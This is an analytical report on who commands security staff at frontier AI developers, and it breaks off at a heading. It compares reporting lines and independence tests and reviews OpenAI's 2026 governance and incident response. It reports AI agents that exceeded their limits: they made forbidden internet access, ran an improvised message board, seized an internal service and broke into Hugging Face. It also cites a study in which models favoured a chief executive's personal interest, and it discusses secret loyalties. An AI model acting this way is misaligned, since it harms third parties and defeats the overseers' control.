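# Who controls the security function at a frontier AI developer, and whether its rules bind executives

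## What a security function can do, and what would make it independent

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most advanced AI models that anyone can currently build. Each has a security function, meaning the staff who control access, monitoring, investigations and physical protection. The executive responsible for protecting the company's systems and data is usually called the chief information security officer, or CISO. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap covers preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models under "security", and preventing their dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" under a separate heading.

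Security staff can do this work only because they have powers their colleagues lack, and somebody directs how they use those powers. An officer's reporting line leads to the person or body that directs, appraises and pays the officer and can dismiss them. People who write about AI companies disagree about where that line should lead. Some would keep it with the chief executive, and some would move it to the board of directors, or partly to a body outside the company. Others care more about having security rules that no executive can waive. Some also worry that an independent security service would itself become a danger.

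### What the staff are guarding

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run or alter it. Stealing them is attractive because training a model costs far more than running one. According to a study of how to secure weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model from a copy of its weights cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief can also run the copy on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor or restrict it.

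A guardrail-free model is a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Such versions are fairly ordinary. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that employees of AI companies already use "helpful-only" models with few guardrails. Anthropic lets some users, whom it vets by hand, use models without its filters restricting the output. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can also remove guardrails, and technical staff constantly fine-tune models for research.

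A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, deliberately put into a model. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work took so much technical labour. It expected this to become easier as AI systems took over more of that labour. The judgement is eighteen months old, a long time in this field. Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought report's three authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a secret loyalty need not be widespread. If a tenth of a country's military AI systems served a plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis, that could be enough.

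### The powers of the security staff

Control of access comes first because most other protections depend on it. In 2023 Anthropic set out the principle that nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it temporarily and give a business reason. Its 2025 report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, describes how this works for model weights. An employee who wants access has to log in with a physical security key, state a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

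Requiring a second person to approve access is a strong protection against a thief, because one stolen account is no longer enough to get in. It is weaker when the requester can fire the approver, who may not feel free to refuse. The power to revoke access can also be misused. Security staff who can shut down an account during a break-in can just as quickly lock out a researcher who has started asking awkward questions, and the researcher would see the same error message either way.

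Administrator rights let a person create accounts, change other people's permissions and switch off controls. Somebody must have these rights, or nobody could repair a broken system. But an administrator can also undo a security measure. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, though it called these limits preliminary in 2025. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so a slow enough connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes more than eleven days. If an administrator raises the limit to one gigabyte a second, it takes about seventeen minutes.

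The usual remedy is to make administrators depend on one another. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends requiring two or more administrators to act together on security-critical tasks. It also recommends separation of duties, dividing work so that no one person or team can carry out a system-wide operation alone. Forethought would apply the same division to making a model, with different teams writing the rules for its behaviour, producing the training data and running the training. It concedes that two people could still conspire, one writing bad code and the other approving it. Exceptions are another weakness, because whoever can grant them can get round the rule. They are normal in a working company, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still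 had to do in 2025.

Logs record who did what on which system and when. Investigators use them to reconstruct a break-in, and automated alerts based on them may catch one in progress. A person who controls the logs can also read them to learn what a troublesome employee has been looking at, or delete them to hide their own activity. Companies also have a legitimate reason to be wary of logs because, as Forethought points out, a court can subpoena them and the other side can use them as evidence. Forethought also suggests a check that does not depend on logs alone, in which staff compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights right after training and store it in several safe places. If someone later tampers with the weights, their fingerprint will no longer match the stored one.

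Security staff also monitor people. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tools that monitor user behaviour and flag unusual activity. A later RAND report on protecting research insights helps explain why monitoring machines is not enough. A company can keep weights on guarded servers, but an insight into how to train a better model also exists in messages, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A company that takes this risk seriously tends to monitor its own researchers, including those who have done nothing wrong.

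A security function's insider-threat programme is its organised effort to prevent, detect and investigate harm by insiders, so whom it should watch depends partly on how "insider" is defined. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, show that the official British definition has changed. Until 2023 the government's authority on personnel security used the word only for people who exploit their legitimate access, or intend to. The term now covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Martin and Mercer prefer a narrow definition based on betrayal of trust. The broad one works better for a question about rank, because it covers chief executives as well as contractors without accusing either of wrongdoing. Martin and Mercer also observe that insiders may have authority over others, which matters a good deal if, as Forethought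 argues, senior executives are the most serious insider threat.

A security function also investigates leaks. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, an undated job advertisement, describes a role looking into suspected leaks and insider risk around unreleased products. The investigator uses building access records, visitor logs, device logs, data from collaboration tools and communications metadata (who contacted whom and when, without the content). These records would help to catch someone selling a prototype's design. They would also help to find an employee who had told a journalist or a regulator about a safety problem, because the two can look much alike in such records. The advertisement describes what OpenAI wants from the job and is not evidence that OpenAI has used it to find employees who report safety problems.

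Physical protection raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst*, another undated advertisement, seeks someone to assess threats to executives, employees and sites, investigate "persons of interest" and follow activist developments that may create physical risks. Executives of well-known companies do receive threats, so the need is real. But the posting covers "violent or disruptive threats", and a peaceful protest can be disruptive. The security staff and whoever directs them have to decide where an interest in the risk a protester poses becomes an interest in the protester's opinions.

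### Six tests of independence

To call a head of security "independent" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have only one of them in mind. It is more useful to ask six separate questions:

- Who appoints the head of security?
- Who can dismiss that person?
- Who sets the pay and the department's budget?
- Who receives the department's reports before anyone has edited them?
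- Who can overrule a refusal?
- Who can read the logs, and who can delete them?

The power to dismiss the head of security affects independence more than the power to appoint one, since a chief executive may choose someone stubborn and a board someone pliable. The officer always knows that dismissal is possible, so the power has an effect even if nobody uses it. Control of the budget is a less visible form of influence. Anthropic's public 2025 standard expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and the company reported 5.2 per cent in security and related roles. Such a figure makes a deep cut easier to spot, but it would not reveal that the company had moved people from investigations to, say, office access.

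One test of a security function's independence is whether its reports reach the board unedited, because the board cannot act on a warning it has never seen. If the head of security's findings go through the chief executive's office first, a sentence about the chief executive may be cut. Another test is whether executives can overrule a security officer. An executive does not need to punish an officer who refuses a request if another administrator will carry it out. Independence also depends on who controls the logs, because that person can determine whether anyone is able to find out later what happened.

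The Frontier Model Forum brief partly addresses the last two questions through its two-administrator rule and its advice on access records, and it encourages independent audits. It does not recommend who should appoint, dismiss or pay the head of security. That is understandable in a technical document, but it leaves the company free to choose anyone as the approver.

An officer can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and two hypothetical officers show how much the results can differ. The board's officer has dual reporting, which means answering to management for daily work and to the board for judgement and tenure.

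| Test | The board's officer | The chief executive's officer |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The board | The chief executive |
| Dismissal | The board | The chief executive |
| Pay and budget | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| Unedited reports | The chief executive, who sends the board a summary | The chief executive and the board, at the same time |
| Overruling a refusal | The chief executive | The chief executive, in writing |
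| Logs | The chief executive's administrators can read and delete them | Outside auditors can read them; nobody can delete them |

A chief executive who wanted to do something in secret might find it harder at the company where the security officer reports to the chief executive, because the logs would survive and the board would hear about it. This is so even though the officer who reports to the board looks far more independent on an organisation chart. Either officer may get a smaller team next year for annoying the chief executive, but the chief executive can fire only the one who reports to them, and that officer may grow more accommodating over time. Which weakness is worse depends on whether one is more worried about a single hidden act or about an officer who gradually becomes less willing to object.

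Reporting lines may come to matter for AI models as well as for people. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said that it was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes in repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight frontier models gave investment advice to a fictional company in 5,757 trials. The facts about each investment stayed the same. Only the two sentences telling the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor changed. The results suggest that models acted in the chief executive's personal interest. Investment advice differs greatly from security review, and the experiment cannot show how a human officer would behave, but it gives some reason to doubt that replacing a human approver with a model would make approval independent.

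### A request on a Saturday night

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of an AI developer calls the security desk late on a Saturday night, where one officer is on duty. The chief executive wants to use a guardrail-free version of the company's newest model from home for two hours, with no log of the session. The officer calls back on a known number and confirms that the caller is the chief executive.

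The chief executive has plausible reasons for requesting unlogged access to the model without its safeguards. On Monday the chief executive must brief a government agency on what the model can do in that state, and wants to see this first-hand. The company is also fighting a lawsuit, and the other side's lawyers could obtain a record of the session. The security officer offers access with the log switched on, but the chief executive declines.

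Forethought anticipated roughly this kind of request, warning that chief executives could demand unrestricted access without monitoring on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Ordinary emergency access lets someone override a control in a crisis, but it leaves a record and triggers later review. This request falls outside that procedure because the chief executive wants to override the control without leaving a record.

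If the desk agrees, the chief executive may well just try some alarming questions, take notes and give a better briefing on Monday. But nobody could check afterwards that this was all that happened. In the same two hours, the chief executive could ask the model how to outmanoeuvre the board or break into a rival's systems, or start planning how to give the next model a secret loyalty. The next request for an unlogged session would also have a precedent, so the officer on duty that night would find it harder to refuse.

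If the desk refuses, a junior employee has overruled the chief executive, whom the board chose to run the company, without evidence of bad intent. The briefing may suffer, and the employee may soon lose their job. The refusal may not even hold if the chief executive can find another administrator who will comply. A desk that can refuse this request can perhaps refuse others for its own reasons, in which case somebody would need the power to overrule it.

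Before answering, the officer would also want to know who can dismiss the person who refuses, and whether any written rule applies to a caller of this rank.

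## Who commands security at the leading developers now

OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail who oversees the safety of their models, meaning who reviews test results, approves the safety framework and can delay a launch. They have disclosed much less about who commands the security staff who grant access, read logs and open investigations. The two jobs overlap, since anyone worried about a dangerous model will also want its weights guarded. But a director who can stop a product launch may still have no say in whether security staff keep a log.

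### The security chiefs at OpenAI

OpenAI already had a head of security, Matt Knight, when it hired Dane Stuckey as CISO in October 2024. Stuckey came from the data-analytics company Palantir, where he had been CISO for more than six years. According to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, he said he would work alongside Knight. That leaves it unclear which of them had final authority, and the article does not name a superior for either man.

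OpenAI told Reuters that it had a strong approach to security under Stuckey, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express in early November 2026. Reuters was following up the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge, which the US Department of Justice made public on 13 October in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), has not been proven.

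According to two people familiar with the matter, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had also recently taken charge of security work alongside Stuckey's, an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", which is probably the same episode. OpenAI has since announced that it is planning another sprint.

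A CISO could hardly have done this alone. Product engineers normally work for product executives, and it takes one of those executives, or their boss, to pull so many people off their projects. But the same executive can send them back when a launch falls behind. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is one former employee's opinion, and the August reassignment is some evidence against it, though the reassignment came only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

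Neither article makes clear whether Stuckey directs Sottiaux's initiative at OpenAI, advises on it or runs his own department alongside it. It is also unclear who could dismiss Stuckey. These two points matter most to an officer who has to refuse a request.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six months after it had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees also sat on it, including Knight, the head of security. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own management, and Knight served alongside directors, but Altman was one of them. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone,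 a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined the committee in June.

Altman's membership lasted less than four months. On 16 September, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. None of the five employees remained a member.

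This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it also meant that the head of security no longer sat on the committee. OpenAI promised instead that the SSC would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. It did not say who would choose those representatives, or whether they could meet the committee without an executive present. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

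The SSC gained the power to approve the framework that sets OpenAI's criteria for launching a model. Along with the full board, it could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left some doubt about whether the committee could order a delay if the rest of the board disagreed.

The SSC's formal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under a nonprofit parent called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the SSC remained a committee of the Foundation and could require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would have permitted the release. Kolter would sit on the Foundation's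 board but would attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. By September 2026 the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account that draws on TechCrunch.

The power to stop a release does not help much with the Saturday night request, which does not involve a release. The SSC also oversees the "safety and security processes" that guide model development, so it could ask about the episode afterwards if someone told it. Neither of OpenAI's 2024 announcements gave the committee power to appoint or dismiss the head of security, set the department's budget or read its logs, and neither named any executive as bound by the controls.

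Even on launches, management ordinarily makes the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The SSC can review that decision and ask for reports, but in practice most cases will probably never reach it unless an employee or an executive brings them.

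### What the committee hears

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who has a deep knowledge of the technology, joined the SSC and the Foundation's board. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model could threaten the people who built it. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

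In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but cautioned that these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a model. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

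Christiano's statement is about AI systems that escape human control. It does not discuss thieves, executives who misuse a model, or who should direct the security staff. A short personal statement need not cover these subjects, but their absence fits the general pattern in which oversight of the models gets most of the attention. A member like Christiano makes it more likely that somebody will ask management awkward questions about a technical briefing, though he can only question what he knows about.

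Directors have sometimes learned about security problems directly from employees. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, staff took their worries about lax security to top leaders and the board, and some had raised concerns internally even before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. (OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.)

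The board heard some warnings, but it is harder to tell whether it acted on them. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. This account rests largely on five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters after an embarrassing arrest. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in its security programme.

OpenAI's own commitments provide a slightly better check. When it announced the independent SSC in September 2024, the company said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", which means limiting what each employee can see. Yet the five people said it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anybody with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026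 and from there reached some internal systems, including that repository.

OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Both accounts can be true, but an outsider cannot tell from them how far the segmentation had progressed in two years, or whether the SSC ever asked about it.

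### The reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI's safety staff, who study and reduce the dangers of its models, are separate from the security staff under Stuckey. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported on 11 July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role of the departing head, Johannes Heidecke. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, and the safety department came under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI kept the separate post of head of preparedness to anticipate severe risks from future models.

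Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger as a way to give safety engineers a say much earlier, while colleagues are still developing a model and designing the product. His argument is reasonable, since a safety team that sees a model only a week before launch can do little except object. But the safety team now answers to an executive who also has to deliver research and will sometimes have to choose between research and safety. The team's warnings about a research project also have to go through that executive before they reach anyone higher.

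Over the same summer OpenAI placed an initiative to secure its internal systems under Sottiaux, a product executive. In both cases the company kept security work close to the people doing the building rather than at a distance from them. It may well have been right that this gets problems fixed faster, but the arrangement does little in the rarer case where staff ought to stop the senior person.

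David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in late September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information.

The dispute over these dismissals shows several parts of the company using powers that usually belong to security. In an account reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation examining the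 summer's break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that work.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni then went above management in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, appealing to the SSC and two advisory bodies because they considered all three bodies responsible for overseeing safety. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated with board members and top executives in their dealings with outside parties. If they are right, they were fired even though some directors knew about those dealings.

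OpenAI's research leaders rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in full in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they attributed the dismissals to clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because, they said, employment matters are private, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

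The statement also omitted who had carried out the investigation and whether the SSC had seen its findings. This matters whether or not the researchers leaked secrets. If they did, an independent review would have made the decision easier to believe, and if they did not, the branch of the company whose work they had criticised was also responsible for defending their removal.

### Anthropic's scaling officer and its trust

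Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps enforce its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the role in October 2024. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer approved training and deployment decisions, oversaw the policy's implementation and received reports of non-compliance. Because the policy included security standards, Kaplan could judge whether security was good enough for a given model. Running the security staff was a separate job, held in 2024 by Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer.

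The 2025 policy also let staff report possible non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more board members. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any non-compliance that posed a material risk.

This comes closer to a rule about a named executive than anything in OpenAI's two announcements about the SSC, but that executive was the scaling officer. A report about the chief executive would have gone by the ordinary route to Kaplan, a fellow co-founder who ran the company with him. Kaplan might have handled such a report well, but an employee would still have had reason to hesitate before making it. Version 3 of the policy replaced this text in 2026, so these details describe the 2025 arrangement and may no longer hold.

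Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company and have the right to choose some of its directors, rising over time to a majority. They can therefore change who supervises the chief executive. They do not supervise the security staff, who would be unlikely to call a trustee about an urgent problem.

The trust's independence also depends on who serves on it. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who had been a trustee since January, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that the four-member trust was looking for a successor. Nothing suggests he did anything improper, and he stepped down before taking the job. But a trustee who might later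 want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Making former trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would lessen this concern but make trustees somewhat harder to recruit.

The appointment also shows that developers do not always keep reporting lines secret. A spokesperson told Reuters that Cuéllar would report to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A developer could disclose its CISO's reporting line just as briefly.

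### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Shareholders in Meta and in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can read about security oversight every year, unlike shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta are listed in the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission has since 2023 required listed companies to disclose how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, which committee, if any, is responsible, which managers handle the risk, and whether they report on it to the board. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet named its audit and compliance committee, and Meta named its audit and risk oversight committee.

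These disclosures cover the whole company, including advertising systems and billions of user accounts, so they reveal little about who may access a frontier model's weights. The rule also doesn't require a company to say who can dismiss its CISO. Still, it does require a yearly statement, which investors can hold against the company if it proves false. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and the same rule would apply to them if they did so in the United States.

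Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger protection, including tighter security for the weights. In the February 2025 version, plans for dealing with a model that reaches a threshold go to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. ("AGI", or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) These bodies consist of the company's own people, who can check a research team but not the executives who appoint them.

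At Meta, Guy Rosen became CISO in 2022. The company's recent hiring in "AI security" concerns the safety of its products instead. In June 2026 Meta recruited three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes tools for testing and restraining AI agents. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Bo Li and Dawn Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, while Sanmi Koyejo would report to Rob Fergus, who heads the fundamental research laboratory FAIR. These reporting lines run inside the AI division and do not show who would handle a request from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for an unlogged session with a model.

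xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 in which it said that it intended to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular kind of risk from its models. This again concerns model safety. An owner for cyberattack risk would worry about what the model could help a customer do, and might have no authority over the administrator who controls the weights.

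In the table, a date shows when the fact was current, and a dash means the documents and reports discussed above do not settle the question.

| Developer | Head of security | Answers to | Board body | Rule that names an executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey, CISO (November 2026); Thibault Sottiaux leads an initiative on internal systems (November 2026) | — | Safety and Security Committee, independent of management since September 2024 | — |
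| Anthropic | Jason Clinton, CISO (2024) | — | Full board, on serious breaches of the scaling policy (2025) | Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to directors (2025, since replaced) |
| Google DeepMind | — | — | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee (2024) | — |
| Meta | Guy Rosen, CISO (appointed 2022) | — | Audit and risk oversight committee (2024) | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | — |

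## The case for keeping security under the chief executive

The case for keeping security under the chief executive is mostly about getting the work done, and it does not assume that chief executives are unusually honest. Much of security work is getting other people to do tedious things, such as rebuilding a system that already works or giving up convenient access, and the chief executive is the one person everyone in the company has to obey.

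### One person in charge

Henri Fayol, a French mining executive who wrote one of the first general books on management, argued in 1916 that an employee should take orders from only one superior, a principle he called unity of command. The principle makes sense during a break-in, when someone has to decide within hours whether to shut down research systems, call the lawyers or warn other companies.

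In July 2026, OpenAI had to respond after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its biggest training runs and moved staff onto security and safety work. A head of security who answered to the board could have asked for these steps, but the research department would have had to agree, or the directors would have had to meet and overrule it.

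Routine security work also depends on the chief executive. Security staff can write a rule that every test environment must be cut off from the internet, but engineers have to build the environments, and the chief executive decides whether those engineers work on isolation or on the next product. A board can approve a larger security budget, but it usually votes on a budget that management has drafted.

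An officer outside management may also hear less, because colleagues tend to be more guarded with someone who reports on them than with someone who shares their goals. In May 2024 The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought OpenAI might have been wrong to separate its long-term safety researchers from its other researchers, partly because this can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". They were discussing safety research, so this is only an analogy for security. Mark Chen defended OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety with research on similar grounds.

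Defenders of this design can also argue that the chief executive is already accountable, because the board can dismiss them. In 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended giving the United States a single president on the grounds that when several people are in charge, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell who was at fault. Similarly, if the head of security reports separately to the board, that person and the chief executive can blame each other after a breach.

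Dismissal is a clumsy way to enforce security rules, however. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. After that, directors are unlikely to dismiss a chief executive over a violation as small as a missing log.

### What heavy security costs

Security controls also slow research. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the break-in, it said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Five weeks later, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) was still on hold.

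A control that slowed all research by 5 per cent would set a developer back about eighteen days over a year. If a rival is only a month or two behind, that is a large part of the lead. A developer that loses its lead may also lose customers and investors, and guarding its own weights does not make the rival's better model safer. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for each control, and the chief executive is well placed to do it because research and security both report to them. A security officer whom the board judged only on breaches would have little reason to stop adding controls.

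Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reply that badly secured American developers have no lead to lose, since China can copy what they make. Based on interviews with more than a hundred specialists, they judge that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, though they do not prove it. Still, racing ahead does not help any developer much if a rival can steal its results.

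A former OpenAI researcher said he suspected a less noble motive. He guessed that the company's leaders knew they would not lose their jobs over bad security, but would lose power if better security made them fall behind. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, but the incentive he described probably exists at any developer. A lost lead is obvious to everyone within months, whereas a theft may never be discovered. The chief executive may be the best-informed person to weigh security against speed and still have a personal reason to favour speed.

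Weak security can also be slow and expensive. By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search some 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is about $15 million a month spent on finding out what has already happened. The cost argument is therefore a good reason to weigh each control carefully, but a weaker reason to let the chief executive do so alone.

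### Where security chiefs report in other industries

Survey estimates of how many CISOs report directly to the chief executive vary widely. Heidrick & Struggles, an executive search firm, surveyed 262 CISOs in 2023 and found that 5 per cent did. Splunk, which sells security software, put the figure at 47 per cent for the same year. Its next survey, conducted in 2024 with 500 security chiefs and 100 board members, put it at 82 per cent.

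Both surveys are commercial, and Splunk sells to the people it questioned. The two figures for 2023 cannot describe the same group of companies. The firms probably reached different kinds of CISO, or respondents understood the question differently. A jump from 47 to 82 per cent in about a year looks too fast to be a real change in how companies work.

The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a CISO who does not report to the chief executive usually reports to another manager, often the chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems. That manager answers to the chief executive. A frontier developer that keeps security inside management is therefore following ordinary practice. But most companies have nothing as dangerous as a frontier model for a chief executive to misuse, so their practice is not strong evidence that the arrangement suits an AI developer.

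### The break-in at Hugging Face

If a single chain of command makes a company fast and accountable, OpenAI's handling of the events of summer 2026 should show it. The break-in happened during tests of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and a dash means that OpenAI's published accounts do not identify who made the decision.

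| Date (2026) | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | — |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a cyber test, which carried on | On-call response staff |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and rebuilt it | The security team |
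| 7 July | The cyber tests resumed | — |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No human directed this |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had contained the attack, disclosed it without knowing who was behind it | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03 UTC; OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 | Incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face | — |
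| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly | — |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible | — |

The last part of this sequence supports the case for central command. Once OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. Within a week it had shut down a valuable research model. The response required researchers, security staff and lawyers to coordinate, and the teams reported regularly to executive leadership.

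The most damaging failure was that the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the team had seen in May. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them. One of the best arguments for keeping security inside management is that information travels more easily there, but in this case it did not travel far enough in about six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

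A different reporting line probably would not have changed the decision of 27 June. On-call staff looked at an alert, traced it to a known test and advised that the test could continue. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an executive pressured them. A head of security with a protected job would still have relied on the same staff and the same alert, and those staff would not have called a director about a port scan.

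The restart on 7 July is a better example of a decision that an officer with no stake in the research might have changed. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that agents had gained administrator control of one of its internal services. Such an officer might have insisted on knowing exactly what the agents had been doing there before the tests resumed, and could have found the record of the message board. But this is a guess, since the officer would also have started without the May report.

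OpenAI's own remedy is more about delegating authority than about rank. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed after the alert before anything was stopped, and in that time the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The new rule should help because a junior responder no longer needs to find someone senior before pausing the activity. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that having a single chief executive had not made this clear to people further down.

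Keeping security under the chief executive gives outsiders one named person to hold accountable, but it does not show who made which decisions. *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that on 9 September US Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman a letter claiming that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. OpenAI's account confirms that some employees knew of some misbehaviour. It does not show that Altman did, and METR's outside review did not establish when the company became aware.

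### The Medicare portal

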